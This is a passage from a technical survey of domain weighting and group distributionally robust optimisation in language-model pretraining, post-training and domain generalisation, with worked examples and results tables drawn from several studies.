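MMLU has 14,042 questions, so its scores have a standard error of about 0.4 points, and most of the differences in that column could be chance. The gains on GSM8K are real, but sampling more mathematics produces similar gains. A factor of 4 at 7:1 gives almost the same scores as ordinary training at 3:1, and ordinary training at 1:1 has the highest GSM8K score in the table. Scaling looks most useful when there is no more mathematics to sample.

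Li and colleagues avoid searching for the factor by setting it during training with a rule called LARE. Each domain's factor is proportional to $1/\sqrt{L_d}$, where $L_d$ is a running average of its loss, and the factors average one over the tokens that count towards the loss. If web text has a loss of 3.0 and makes up 90% of those tokens, and mathematics has a loss of 0.5 and makes up 10%, the factors are 0.87 and 2.14. The rule comes from a model of classification with noisy labels, in which gradient noise grows with the square root of the loss. LARE therefore gives more weight to domains with low losses, the opposite of group DRO, and does not protect the worst domain.

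The longest run used 240 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code in the ratio 7:0.5:0.5. Compared with the same mixture without scaling, LARE raised GSM8K from 29.7% to 46.8%, HumanEval from 17.7% to 24.4% and MMLU from 34.1% to 35.0%. Raising the share of mathematics to a quarter would have required about 3.5 passes through the 17 billion tokens available, which is within the Olmix limit, so sampling more mathematics might have worked as well as LARE here too.

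LARE can also overcorrect. When web text and mathematics had equal shares, it still gave mathematics the larger factor, and MMLU fell by 0.5 to 0.9 points with all three optimisers.

### Do rankings from small runs hold at scale?

RegMix, Olmix and Poolside's method all assume that a mixture that does well in a small model will also do well in a large one. The correlation of about 0.9 in the Olmix tests supports this when going from 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The correlation was lower for 1-million-parameter models, which casts doubt on using proxies that small, although ByDoRe used one to find good mixtures for 1-billion-parameter models. Chen and colleagues note that RegMix's public code builds models closer to 15 million parameters than to the stated 1 million.

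Small models can fail to identify the best mixture even when the correlation over many mixtures is high. In the Olmix tests, the mixture with the lowest predicted loss for small models was not the best for the large ones. Adding a KL penalty to keep the mixture closer to natural proportions raised the predicted loss but improved the large model. Without the penalty, the optimiser had apparently exploited errors in the fitted function, or differences between small and large models.

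The mixtures in the small runs must also differ enough for their effects to show. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) divided web text into 288 domains and limited each domain's weight. Random mixtures within these limits had to stay close to natural proportions, so their scores hardly varied. A function fitted to models with 30 million parameters then ranked mixtures for models with 60 and 100 million with a correlation of at most 0.42. When each mixture instead gave nearly every domain either its maximum weight or none, the correlation was at least 0.95.

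That is only a threefold increase in size. Baniecki and colleagues also used models with 100 million parameters to choose mixtures for one with 4 billion. Their mixtures gave relative improvements over those from random sampling of 14% on GSM8K and 46% on the coding benchmark MBPP. This shows that results from small models can still be used to distinguish better mixtures from worse ones for a model 40 times the size, but it doesn't show that they can be used to identify the best mixture.

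Other evidence suggests that weights chosen with a small model may not suit a larger one. DoReMi's weights changed greatly with the size of the proxy model. In the GRAPE experiments, the 0.7-billion-parameter model ended with most of its task weight on a single hard task, while the smaller model spread its weight over several. Poolside reduced this risk by testing its mixture at an intermediate scale, on 25 times as many tokens as each small model had seen, before using it for XS.2.

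## Domain weights in post-training

In post-training, developers train a pretrained language model further on people's preferences, on problems with checkable answers, or on the outputs of other models. A domain in this stage may be a group of annotators, a level of difficulty, or a skill such as coding, but it is rarely a source of text. Each domain also gives a weaker signal, because a long answer to a mathematics problem may yield only a single result, right or wrong, whereas in pretraining every token has a loss. Weights based on the highest loss are therefore more likely to reflect noise.

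### Preferences that differ between groups of people

Preference data consist of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one of which, $y^+$, an annotator preferred to the other, $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on such pairs with the loss

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}.$$

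Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model moves probability from the rejected response to the preferred one.

When annotators disagree, this loss favours the majority. Suppose that 80% of the pairs come from people who prefer response 1 to response 2, and 20% from people with the opposite preference. Ordinary training ends with a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Group DRO would make the model assign equal probability to the two preferences, with a loss of 0.69 for both groups.

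*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the group DRO objective to this loss, with each group of annotators as a domain. It also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group instead of being indifferent between the answers they disagree on. The groups then conflict only because capacity or data is limited.

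Their algorithm draws examples in natural proportions and corrects for this in the update. If domain $d$ has $n_d$ of the $n$ examples and supplies the current one, its weight changes to

$$w_d \leftarrow w_d \exp\!\Big(\eta_w \frac{n}{n_d}\, \ell\Big).$$

The algorithm then rescales all the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step scaled by $w_d\, n/n_d$. A small domain appears less often but has a larger factor, so its exponent grows at the right rate on average, though with more noise. The bound on the optimality gap still shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, but it grows with the square root of $n/n_{\min}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest domain. With two domains, cutting the smaller one from half of the data to 1% makes the bound about seven times as large.

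To balance average and worst-domain performance, Ramesh and colleagues propose the convex combination of the two losses described earlier. With five domains, equal reference weights and half of the total weight on the worst-domain loss, every domain keeps a weight of at least 0.1. They leave the choice of how much weight to give each loss to later work.

The first tests of the worst-case version used simulated preferences from two groups. When the groups differed only in size (20% and 80%), the robust method was at most slightly better than importance weighting. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, importance weighting had no effect and the robust method lowered the worst-domain loss. A lower loss didn't always mean better choices. In one set of simulations, a robust version with a squared loss overfitted and chose worse responses for the worst group than its non-robust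 counterpart did.

The test on real opinions used a model with 2 billion parameters and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, the robust method had lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst country than ordinary training, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries.

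Most of the added weight went to the second and fifth countries, where the model had done worst before preference training. If the numbering follows the order of the list above, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data. In that case, the method would have corrected a difference in difficulty that weighting by size would have missed. The method protects countries but not minorities within them, because each country's most common answer stands for everyone there. Ramesh and colleagues also expect no significant advantage when the groups are equal in size and difficulty.

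### Difficulty levels in reinforcement learning

Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO. The abbreviation usually stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning method in which a "group" is a set of the model's attempts at one problem. A program checks the answers, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's mean more likely and the others less likely.

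If all four attempts at a problem succeed or all four fail, every attempt's reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves half the time gives a signal in 88% of cases, compared with 19% for one that it solves 5% of the time. Twelve attempts would raise that 19% to 46%. The choice of problems and the number of attempts therefore both affect how much the model learns.

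*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* adjusts each of these with a separate set of weights. The domains are ten difficulty levels defined by the algorithm during training. For each problem, the algorithm records whether any of eight attempts succeeded, averages this over recent steps, and assigns the problem to a level by this average (below 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on). A problem changes level only when its average crosses the boundary by a margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.

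The first rule, the prompt adversary, multiplies the update from each problem by a weight for its level. It keeps a score $S_b$ for level $b$,

$$S_b \leftarrow 0.88\, S_b + 0.12\, \bar\ell_b, \qquad \text{weight} \propto e^{0.65\, S_b},$$

where $\bar\ell_b$ is the average loss on that level in the current batch. The score is a moving average, not a sum, so the influence of one batch halves about every five steps. The weights thus follow the KL-penalised objective with equal reference weights instead of accumulating as in the original group DRO algorithm.

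These weights moved towards levels where 60% to 90% of recent checks had found a correct answer, rather than towards the hardest problems. This may be because the loss uses rewards measured from each problem's own mean, so it is close to zero on fresh attempts even when every answer is wrong. The rule works more like a curriculum than a way to protect the level with the lowest accuracy.

The second rule, the rollout adversary, decides how many attempts to make at each level while keeping the mean at four. If one attempt at level $b$ has a noise variance of $v_b$, then $n_b$ attempts reduce it to about $v_b/n_b$, and one more attempt lowers it by about $v_b/n_b^2$. The best allocation makes this last quantity equal across levels, so

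$$n_b \propto \sqrt{v_b}.$$

When two levels are equally common and have variances of 1 and 9, the best numbers of attempts are 2 and 6. This gives an average noise variance of 1.0, compared with 1.25 for four attempts each. The algorithm isn't given the variances, so it learns from earlier results which numbers of attempts work well. It also applies a penalty to each attempt, which rises when the mean number of attempts exceeds four.

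The researchers trained models of three sizes on about 14,100 mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and science benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary training | Weights on problems | Weights on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
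| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points; the study's headline figures of 9% to 13% are relative gains. Each result comes from the run's best checkpoint, which favors methods whose scores fluctuate, but the gains appear at all three sizes. The study did not test the two rules together.

The table shows average performance. Evidence on worst-domain performance comes from a smaller test on the MATH benchmark. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with a plainer version of group DRO and 39.6% with the moving-average version. The plainer version ended up with most of its weight on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for the moving-average version. This fits the idea that smoothing keeps the weights from concentrating on a few noisy groups.

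### How noise builds up in the weights

*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) examines the noise problem. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The study used a student with 3 billion parameters and three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The student wrote an answer to each prompt, and the loss was the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the teacher for the prompt's domain.

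The researchers first ran the usual exponential update, with each domain's loss divided by its level at the start of training. Let $\ell_d^{(s)}$ be the resulting loss on domain $d$ at step $s$. From equal starting weights, the log-ratio of the weights on domains A and B after $t$ steps is

$$\log\frac{w_A}{w_B} = \eta_w \sum_{s=1}^{t} \big(\ell_A^{(s)} - \ell_B^{(s)}\big).$$

Each measured loss is the true loss times a noise factor, $\ell_d^{(s)} = L_d^{(s)} e^{\xi_d^{(s)}}$, where $\xi_d^{(s)}$ has a mean of zero. Substituting this splits the sum in two:

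$$\eta_w \sum_{s} \big(L_A^{(s)} - L_B^{(s)}\big) \;+\; \eta_w \sum_{s} \Big[L_A^{(s)}\big(e^{\xi_A^{(s)}} - 1\big) - L_B^{(s)}\big(e^{\xi_B^{(s)}} - 1\big)\Big].$$

The first sum is the real difference between the domains. The second is accumulated noise, and nothing in the update removes it.

Suppose both true losses stay at 1, B has no noise, and A's $\xi$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the study's step size of 0.03, independent errors typically contribute about 0.22 to the log-ratio after 150 steps. The log-ratio also drifts steadily because $e^\xi$ averages 1.13, not 1. The drift adds 0.60 over the same 150 steps, which gives A 1.8 times B's weight although the two domains are equally good. A longer run makes this bias worse, because the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps while random errors grow only with its square root.

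A single large loss is just as persistent. A measured loss of $M$ adds $\eta_w M$ to the exponent, and that term stays there at every later step. No equally large negative value can cancel it, because a loss can't fall below zero.

Both effects matched what happened in training. The domain with the highest measured loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. In more than half of the steps without a spike, the gap between the highest and second-highest domain losses was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. The loss on code once rose to about 30 times its typical level within a dozen steps. The weight on code went from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even though code was no longer the worst domain.

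The formula shows why the weight did not recover. A rise from 0.30 to 0.56 multiplies the odds in favour of code by three. At a step size of 0.03, this requires code's excess loss, summed over steps, to reach about 36 times the initial loss. If code's loss had then been lower than the others' by a tenth of the initial level at every step, undoing the burst would have taken about 360 steps, but the whole run had 150.

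### A noise floor, clipping and a domain's own best level

The study's own method calculates a base share for each domain every ten steps instead of keeping a running sum. It bases this share on the domain's progress score $r_d$, which is the remaining loss multiplied by how fast that loss has recently fallen. It then adjusts the shares towards domains that have got worse. Three changes make these calculations less sensitive to noise.

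The first makes the allowed distance from equal shares (the radius) depend on the noise. The base share of domain $d$ is

$$p_d = 0.1 + 0.7\, \frac{e^{r_d/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.5\,\max\{r_{\max},\, 4\hat\sigma\},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score and $\hat\sigma$ is its standard error. Without the term $4\hat\sigma$, a domain with any positive score, however small, would get 65% of the prompts if the other two had scores of zero. With it, a lead of one standard error brings only 42%, and the others get 29% each. A clear lead still brings the full 65%.

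To limit the effect of spikes, the method clips each new loss to within a factor of 1.65 of the median of the previous five, so a single value 30 times too high counts as 1.65 times too high. A lasting change takes full effect after three steps. The burst in the code domain took several steps to develop, so clipping alone would have let much of it through. But because the method recalculates the shares each time, the effect of a burst fades after the loss comes back down.

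The third change redefines the worst domain as the one that has regressed most from its own best level. If $\bar\ell_d$ is the current smoothed loss and $\bar\ell_d^*$ is the lowest so far, the final share is

$$w_d \propto p_d \cdot \min\left\{\frac{\bar\ell_d}{\bar\ell_d^*},\, 2\right\},$$

apart from a minimum share. Suppose domain A's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 and then climbs back to 0.4, while B's falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.8. Group DRO favours B, whose loss is higher. The new rule doubles A's share before rescaling, because A's loss is now twice its best level.

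The rule uses each domain's own best level in place of a reference loss, so it needs no reference model. It protects against forgetting, but not against low performance itself. A domain that never improves has a ratio of 1 and a progress score of zero, so both criteria give it a small share. This is sensible if the remaining loss is irreducible, but it harms a domain that only needed more training.

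The table shows benchmark scores in percent, averaged over three runs. The progress-based method, D³-MOPD, also allocates prompts by progress scores but has none of the three changes.

| Benchmark | Fixed mixture | Plain group DRO | Progress-based | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 23.9 | 24.8 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 21.4 | 23.4 | 22.9 | 23.8 |
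| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 21.3 | 22.1 | 22.3 | 23.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.4 | 74.0 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 21.0 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

Plain group DRO beat the fixed mixture on all six benchmarks despite its unstable weights. Part of this lead may come from the initial sampling proportions, since the fixed mixture drew 52% of its prompts from instruction following and 21% from mathematics, while the group DRO runs drew 20% and 40%. The group DRO runs then scaled the losses, whereas the new method changes the sampling, so some of the new method's advantage over plain group DRO may come from less noisy gradients rather than better weights.

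Worst-case weighting also contributes little to the new method's lead. When the researchers removed the adjustment for regressing domains, the average over the six benchmarks stayed at 32.9%. It fell to 32.3% without the noise floor and to 32.6% without clipping. These are single runs, so differences this small are uncertain, but they suggest steadier progress estimates mattered more than protecting the worst domain.

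In a separate test, the researchers added random noise to the code teacher's probabilities from step 30 onward, which made the measured loss about 2.5 times as high. The progress-based method cut code to 18% of the prompts, while the new method kept it at about a third. The new method also had the lower measured loss on code at step 60. Unfortunately, the test did not include plain group DRO, which an inflated loss should mislead.

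### Capped weights for clinical messages

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same instability in supervised fine-tuning, where the correct outputs are known but some domains have very few examples. The task is to label each sentence in messages between patients and clinicians with one or more of nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and to quote the words that justify each code. Each code is treated as a domain. The training set has only 1,268 sentences, and the number of annotations per code ranges from 26 to 930.

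STaR-DRO smooths each domain's loss with a moving average and divides it by the average over the domains in the current batch. It then updates a set of weights with a rule that, unlike the exponential one, can set a weight to exactly zero. These weights don't scale the loss directly. With $m$ domains, an example from domain $d$ has its loss multiplied by

$$1 + (U-1)\left[\frac{m w_d - 1}{m-1}\right]^{0.75}$$

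if $w_d$ is above the equal share $1/m$, and by 1 otherwise. $U$ is the highest possible multiplier. With nine domains and $U = 10$, a domain with a weight of 0.2 has a multiplier of 2.6. Easy domains keep a multiplier of 1, but their relative influence still falls somewhat, because the method divides the total loss by the sum of the multipliers.

The update still adds each step's signal to the earlier weights, so a burst affects the weights for longer than it does in the distillation method. The smoothing and the cap limit the damage.

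In a 3-billion-parameter model, standard group DRO lowered the validation loss averaged over the nine domains from 0.328 to 0.301 but reduced Code F1 by 2.11 points. (F1 combines the share of predicted codes that are correct with the share of true codes that the model finds.) STaR-DRO lowered the loss further, to 0.293, and raised Code F1 by 1.13 points. The loss and F1 can move in opposite directions because the loss covers every output token, including quoted words and punctuation, while Code F1 depends only on the final codes.

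| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning, Code F1 | Standard group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Standard group DRO hurt the three smaller models and helped the largest. STaR-DRO beat standard group DRO at every size, but it gained only one to two points over ordinary fine-tuning, and nothing at 1 billion parameters. The test set has 1,933 sentences, so a one-point difference could partly be chance.

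The cap seems to matter most. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model's Code F1 was 0.55 points below ordinary fine-tuning. The score was still 0.07 points above ordinary fine-tuning without the moving average, and 0.27 above without the division by the batch average. Regularisation also helped, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers. When Fodeh and colleagues raised the penalty on the parameters from 0.01 to 0.1, validation loss fell in all nine domains, and the gap between the best and worst domains shrank from about 0.12 to 0.08.

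## Unlabelled, mislabelled and unseen domains

Group DRO needs a list of domains and a domain label for every training example. The list may leave out a group that matters, and some labels may be wrong or missing. People may also use the model on data that resemble none of the training domains.

### Outside the mixtures

Group DRO's guarantee covers every mixture of the training domains but no other distributions. A version of Colored MNIST shows how a model can do well on all these mixtures and still fail badly on a new domain. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least five. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape has an error rate of 25% in every domain. A classifier that uses only colour has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training domains, but 90% in the new domain, where colour agrees with the label in only 10% of the images.

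| Classifier | Error, training domain 1 | Error, training domain 2 | Error, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Goes by shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Colour gives the lower error in both training domains, so ERM, group DRO and training with any choice of domain weights all produce a classifier that uses colour. Using excess loss doesn't change this, because no classifier does better than colour in either training domain. Colour agrees with the label 80% to 90% of the time in any mixture of the two domains, so its error is at most 20%, but the new domain is not such a mixture.

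In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) calculate how high a classifier's error could be in a new domain. The user draws a diagram of which variables affect which, and marks the relationships that may change. An algorithm then searches for the model of the new domain that fits the diagram and the training data and gives the highest error. On Colored MNIST, where only the colouring could change, the worst-case error was about 95% for ERM and 90% for group DRO, compared with 25% for a classifier trained on greyscale images. Guessing would give 50%.

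ERM's error looks milder on an ordinary benchmark. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) held out one domain of Colored MNIST at a time and reported an average error of 48% for ERM. Because this average covers only a few fixed domains, it can't show how much worse the error would be under another colouring.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also used their search for training. They found the worst domain for the current classifier, added data from it to a collection, trained to minimise the worst-case error over the collection, and repeated. The final classifier had a worst-case error of about 25%. The training step is group DRO on constructed domains, and it worked because the collection eventually included both colourings. ERM and group DRO were run without the diagram, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have performed with the same information.

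A domain can also fall outside the set of mixtures when the data within it changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species in the minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-domain accuracy fell notably for most of the methods it compared.

In one case the protection extends beyond mixtures. Let $f_d(x)$ be the average correct answer for input $x$ in domain $d$, and suppose that the inputs have the same distribution in every domain. If a new domain's function is a weighted average of the others, $f_{\text{new}} = \sum_d q_d f_d$ with $q \in \Delta_m$, then for any model $f$

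$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_{\text{new}}(x) - f(x))^2\big] \le \sum_d q_d\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f_d(x) - f(x))^2\big] \le \max_d \mathbb{E}\big[(f_d(x) - f(x))^2\big].$$

These terms are excess losses, provided that the model class contains the functions involved. For example, the new domain could be a hospital where the risk of a disease rises with age at a rate between those of two training hospitals. Freni and colleagues point out that the result can fail for raw squared error, because the new domain may be noisier than any training domain. The result also requires the new hospital's patients to match those of the training hospitals in age, which they rarely do.

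### Results on unseen domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks on it with nine algorithms. When they chose models using held-out data from the training domains, average accuracy on the unseen domain was 67.0% for ERM and 65.5% for group DRO. No algorithm beat ERM by more than one percentage point.

About three quarters of group DRO's deficit comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. On the other six datasets the average difference is 0.4 points. The ranking also uses average accuracy, which group DRO does not optimise. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that five of these datasets have only four or six domains each, too few to compare tail performance meaningfully.

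*WILDS* has more realistic shifts, and for some datasets it measures performance on the worst region or subgroup. The table gives Koh and colleagues' results for all ten datasets. The metric differs between rows, but higher is always better.

| Task | What changes at test time | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | proportions of known domains | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | new cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
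| Tumours in tissue slides | new hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | new experiments | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Properties of molecules | new structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads in field photos | new places | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Land use from satellite images | later years, and regions | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellite images | new countries, and urban or rural | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews | new reviewers | 53.8 | 53.3 |
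| Code completion | new repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Group DRO wins only on toxic comments, the one dataset whose test domains all appear in the training data. It loses on the other nine, although the differences for tissue slides and product reviews are within the variation between runs. One would expect this pattern from the mixture guarantee.

More recent results suggest that better pretrained features matter more than the choice of objective. In DomainBed, ERM averaged 85.7% accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ERM reached 95.0% by training only a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images. But CLIP's training data probably included many drawings, so sketches may not be an unseen domain for it.

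Reweighting has not closed the gap between seen and unseen domains in newer applications. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that use a language model's internal features to detect malicious prompts. With one model, accuracy was 8.4 points lower on datasets left out of training. Seven standard remedies, including three kinds of reweighting, changed the results on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Group DRO did better on the hard version of Spawrious, an image benchmark with unseen backgrounds. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) reports that Group DRO's average accuracy of 77.7% was the highest among existing methods, but the paper's own method reached 82.2%.

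Freni and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a worst-domain objective can help on unseen domains. They fit an ordinary random forest, keep each tree's splits, and recompute the predicted values to minimise the worst-domain loss. Recomputing the values is a convex problem, so their method avoids the difficulties of training a network with group DRO. In a simulation with three known domains, the method lowered the worst-domain error by 33% and raised the average error by 6%. When all the domains were identical, it did about as well as the ordinary forest.

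They then predicted house prices in California, training on 20 counties and testing on five others. The table shows the squared error in the worst of the five unseen counties.

| Counties held out | Ordinary forest | Worst-domain forest | Group DRO network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set I | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| Set II | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Set III | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.01 |
| Set IV | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.37 |
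| Set V | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.77 |

The worst-domain forest outperformed the ordinary one in four of the five sets, three times by a statistically significant margin. It also did better in 126 of 200 random choices of test counties. The two forests differ only in their objective, so the gain comes from the objective. The group DRO network did worse than the ordinary forest, as in the earlier simulation, but this may be because it is a network rather than because of its objective.

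### What invariance methods assume

In the colour example, a method has to accept a higher error in both training domains to do well in the new one. Group DRO and the objectives between average and worst case never do this, because lowering the loss on every domain always lowers the value of these objectives. Invariance methods can do it because they penalise differences between domains.

One such method, variance risk extrapolation, is among the baselines in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025). The method adds $\beta$ times the variance of the losses to the average loss. With error rates as losses, the colour classifier scores $0.15 + 0.0025\beta$, and the shape classifier scores 0.25 because its two errors are equal. When $\beta$ exceeds 40, the shape classifier has the lower score, so the method selects it.

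This amounts to extrapolating the difference between the training domains. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first domain and 80% in the second. If the trend continued to 70%, predicting from colour would have an error of 30%, which is twice the second domain's error minus the first's. The corresponding weights, −1 and 2, lie outside the simplex, so group DRO does not cover that domain. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, there would have been no difference to extrapolate, and the penalty would not have helped.

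Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. It assumes that relationships that hold in all the training domains will also hold in a new one. In the analysis by Jalaldoust and colleagues, IRM's worst-case error on Colored MNIST was 65%, better than group DRO's 90% but worse than guessing. IRM's penalty also doesn't always produce the intended invariance. On the tissue slides from *WILDS*, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that IRM's predictions still changed when a learned transformation made the images resemble those from another domain.

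Results on realistic data have been poor. IRM did worse than ERM on eight of the nine *WILDS* datasets where Koh and colleagues tested it, scoring 8.2% against ERM's 29.9% on cell images. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, beat ERM only on camera-trap photos and toxic comments. IRM and CORAL both gained about ten points over ERM on toxic comments, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their code, which sampled the minority domain more often.

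Using only direct causes can also discard useful information. In a simulation by Jalaldoust and colleagues, a classifier that used only the causes of the answer had an error of 20% in both training domains and in a new one. Another classifier, which used a feature that the answer affects, had errors of 3% to 5%. It was safe to use because the way the answer affected that feature did not change in the new domain. Knowing this requires information about the new domain that training data alone can't provide.

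### Training without domain labels

When the domains are unknown, CVaR over individual examples can protect against every reweighting of the examples up to some limit. This set of reweightings is so large that CVaR doesn't separate a neglected group from an arbitrary collection of errors. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and CVaR averages over the worst fifth of the examples. A model with 5% errors has a CVaR of 0.25, and one with 10% errors has 0.50. CVaR therefore ranks the models in the same order as ERM, regardless of which groups the errors affect.

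Just Train Twice (JTT), a simpler method, trains a model by ERM, then trains again with the misclassified examples drawn more often, in the hope that they come mainly from the rare domains. Label noise undermines this, because mislabelled examples also count as misclassified when the model predicts their true class. If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 240 images would be mislabelled, four times the number of waterbirds on land.

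*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the reweighting to groups that are simple to describe. A second, small network acts as the adversary. It sees the model's last-layer features and the label of each example, and assigns a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\,(\ell_i - c) \;-\; \beta\, C(v),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss, $c$ is a threshold, and $C(v)$ measures the complexity of the rule that produces the weights. Without the penalty, the adversary would give full weight to every example with a loss above $c$. With it, the adversary needs a simple feature that picks out many such examples at once, such as a land background behind a waterbird. Randomly mislabelled images have no such feature in common.

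The table shows worst-domain accuracy. Group DRO is the only method in it that uses domain labels for the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR over examples | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| JTT | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 86.4 | 80.9 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

The figures for bitrate-constrained DRO are the better of two versions. The constraint closes much of the gap between CVaR and group DRO, but on clean data the method is no better than JTT. When the researchers added random label noise to Waterbirds and CelebA, it clearly outperformed both JTT and CVaR. In a synthetic test, JTT mostly upweighted the mislabelled points, while the constrained adversary upweighted the minority.

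The protection depends on the noise having no simple pattern. If one hospital's labels are unreliable and its images look different, the adversary can put extra weight on that hospital. A neglected group without a simple description would get no extra weight. On new domains the method roughly matched ERM, scoring 71.2% to ERM's 70.6% on tissue slides and 32.3% to ERM's 32.4% in the worst region for land use.

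### Domains that are too coarse or too fine

Even with reliable labels, someone has to decide how finely to divide the data. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients have a rare form of a disease, and that a model makes errors on 60% of them and on 5% of the other patients. The model's overall error rate at that hospital is 10.5%. If its overall error rate at a second hospital is 12%, group DRO with each hospital as one group shifts weight to the second hospital, and the patients with the rare form may end up worse off.

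Dividing the data more finely would expose that group, but it leaves fewer examples for each estimate. If 100 domains each have ten examples and a true error of 20%, there is a 96% chance that at least one will have a measured error of 50% or more. An objective based on the worst measured domain would then give that domain more weight because of sampling noise.

### Wrong labels and missing domains

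Errors in domain labels hide part of a domain's loss. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the examples recorded under domain B really come from A. The recorded loss on B is then

$$\tilde L_B = (1-\rho)\, L_B + \rho\, L_A .$$

With losses of 0.8 on B and 0.2 on A, and $\rho = 0.3$, B appears to have a loss of 0.62. A third domain with a loss of 0.65 would then receive the weight that should go to B. Group DRO still protects performance on mixtures of the recorded domains, but those mixtures no longer include the true B.

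Small domains are the most vulnerable to label errors. On Waterbirds the class is part of the domain's definition, so a wrong class label also puts an image in the wrong domain. If annotators had mislabelled 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds, 35 images would have joined the 56 real waterbirds on land. The mislabelled images would then make up 38% of the domain that group DRO weights most heavily.

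*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts networks pretrained for tabular data. Averaged over five benchmarks, the adapted networks' worst-domain accuracy was 72.6% with estimated domains and 73.7% with the true ones, while group DRO with the true domains reached 71.8%. Estimating the domains therefore lowered accuracy by only about a point on average, but it mattered more in one transfer test. There, results worsened with estimated domains and recovered with the true ones, perhaps because the estimates did not match the groups used for evaluation.

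Leaving a domain out can do more damage. Suppose again that a model predicts one number $t$ with squared error. The right answers are 0 in domain A, 1 in B and −1 in C, which contain 60%, 10% and 30% of the data.

| Objective | $t$ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −0.2 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Group DRO on A and B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Group DRO on A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

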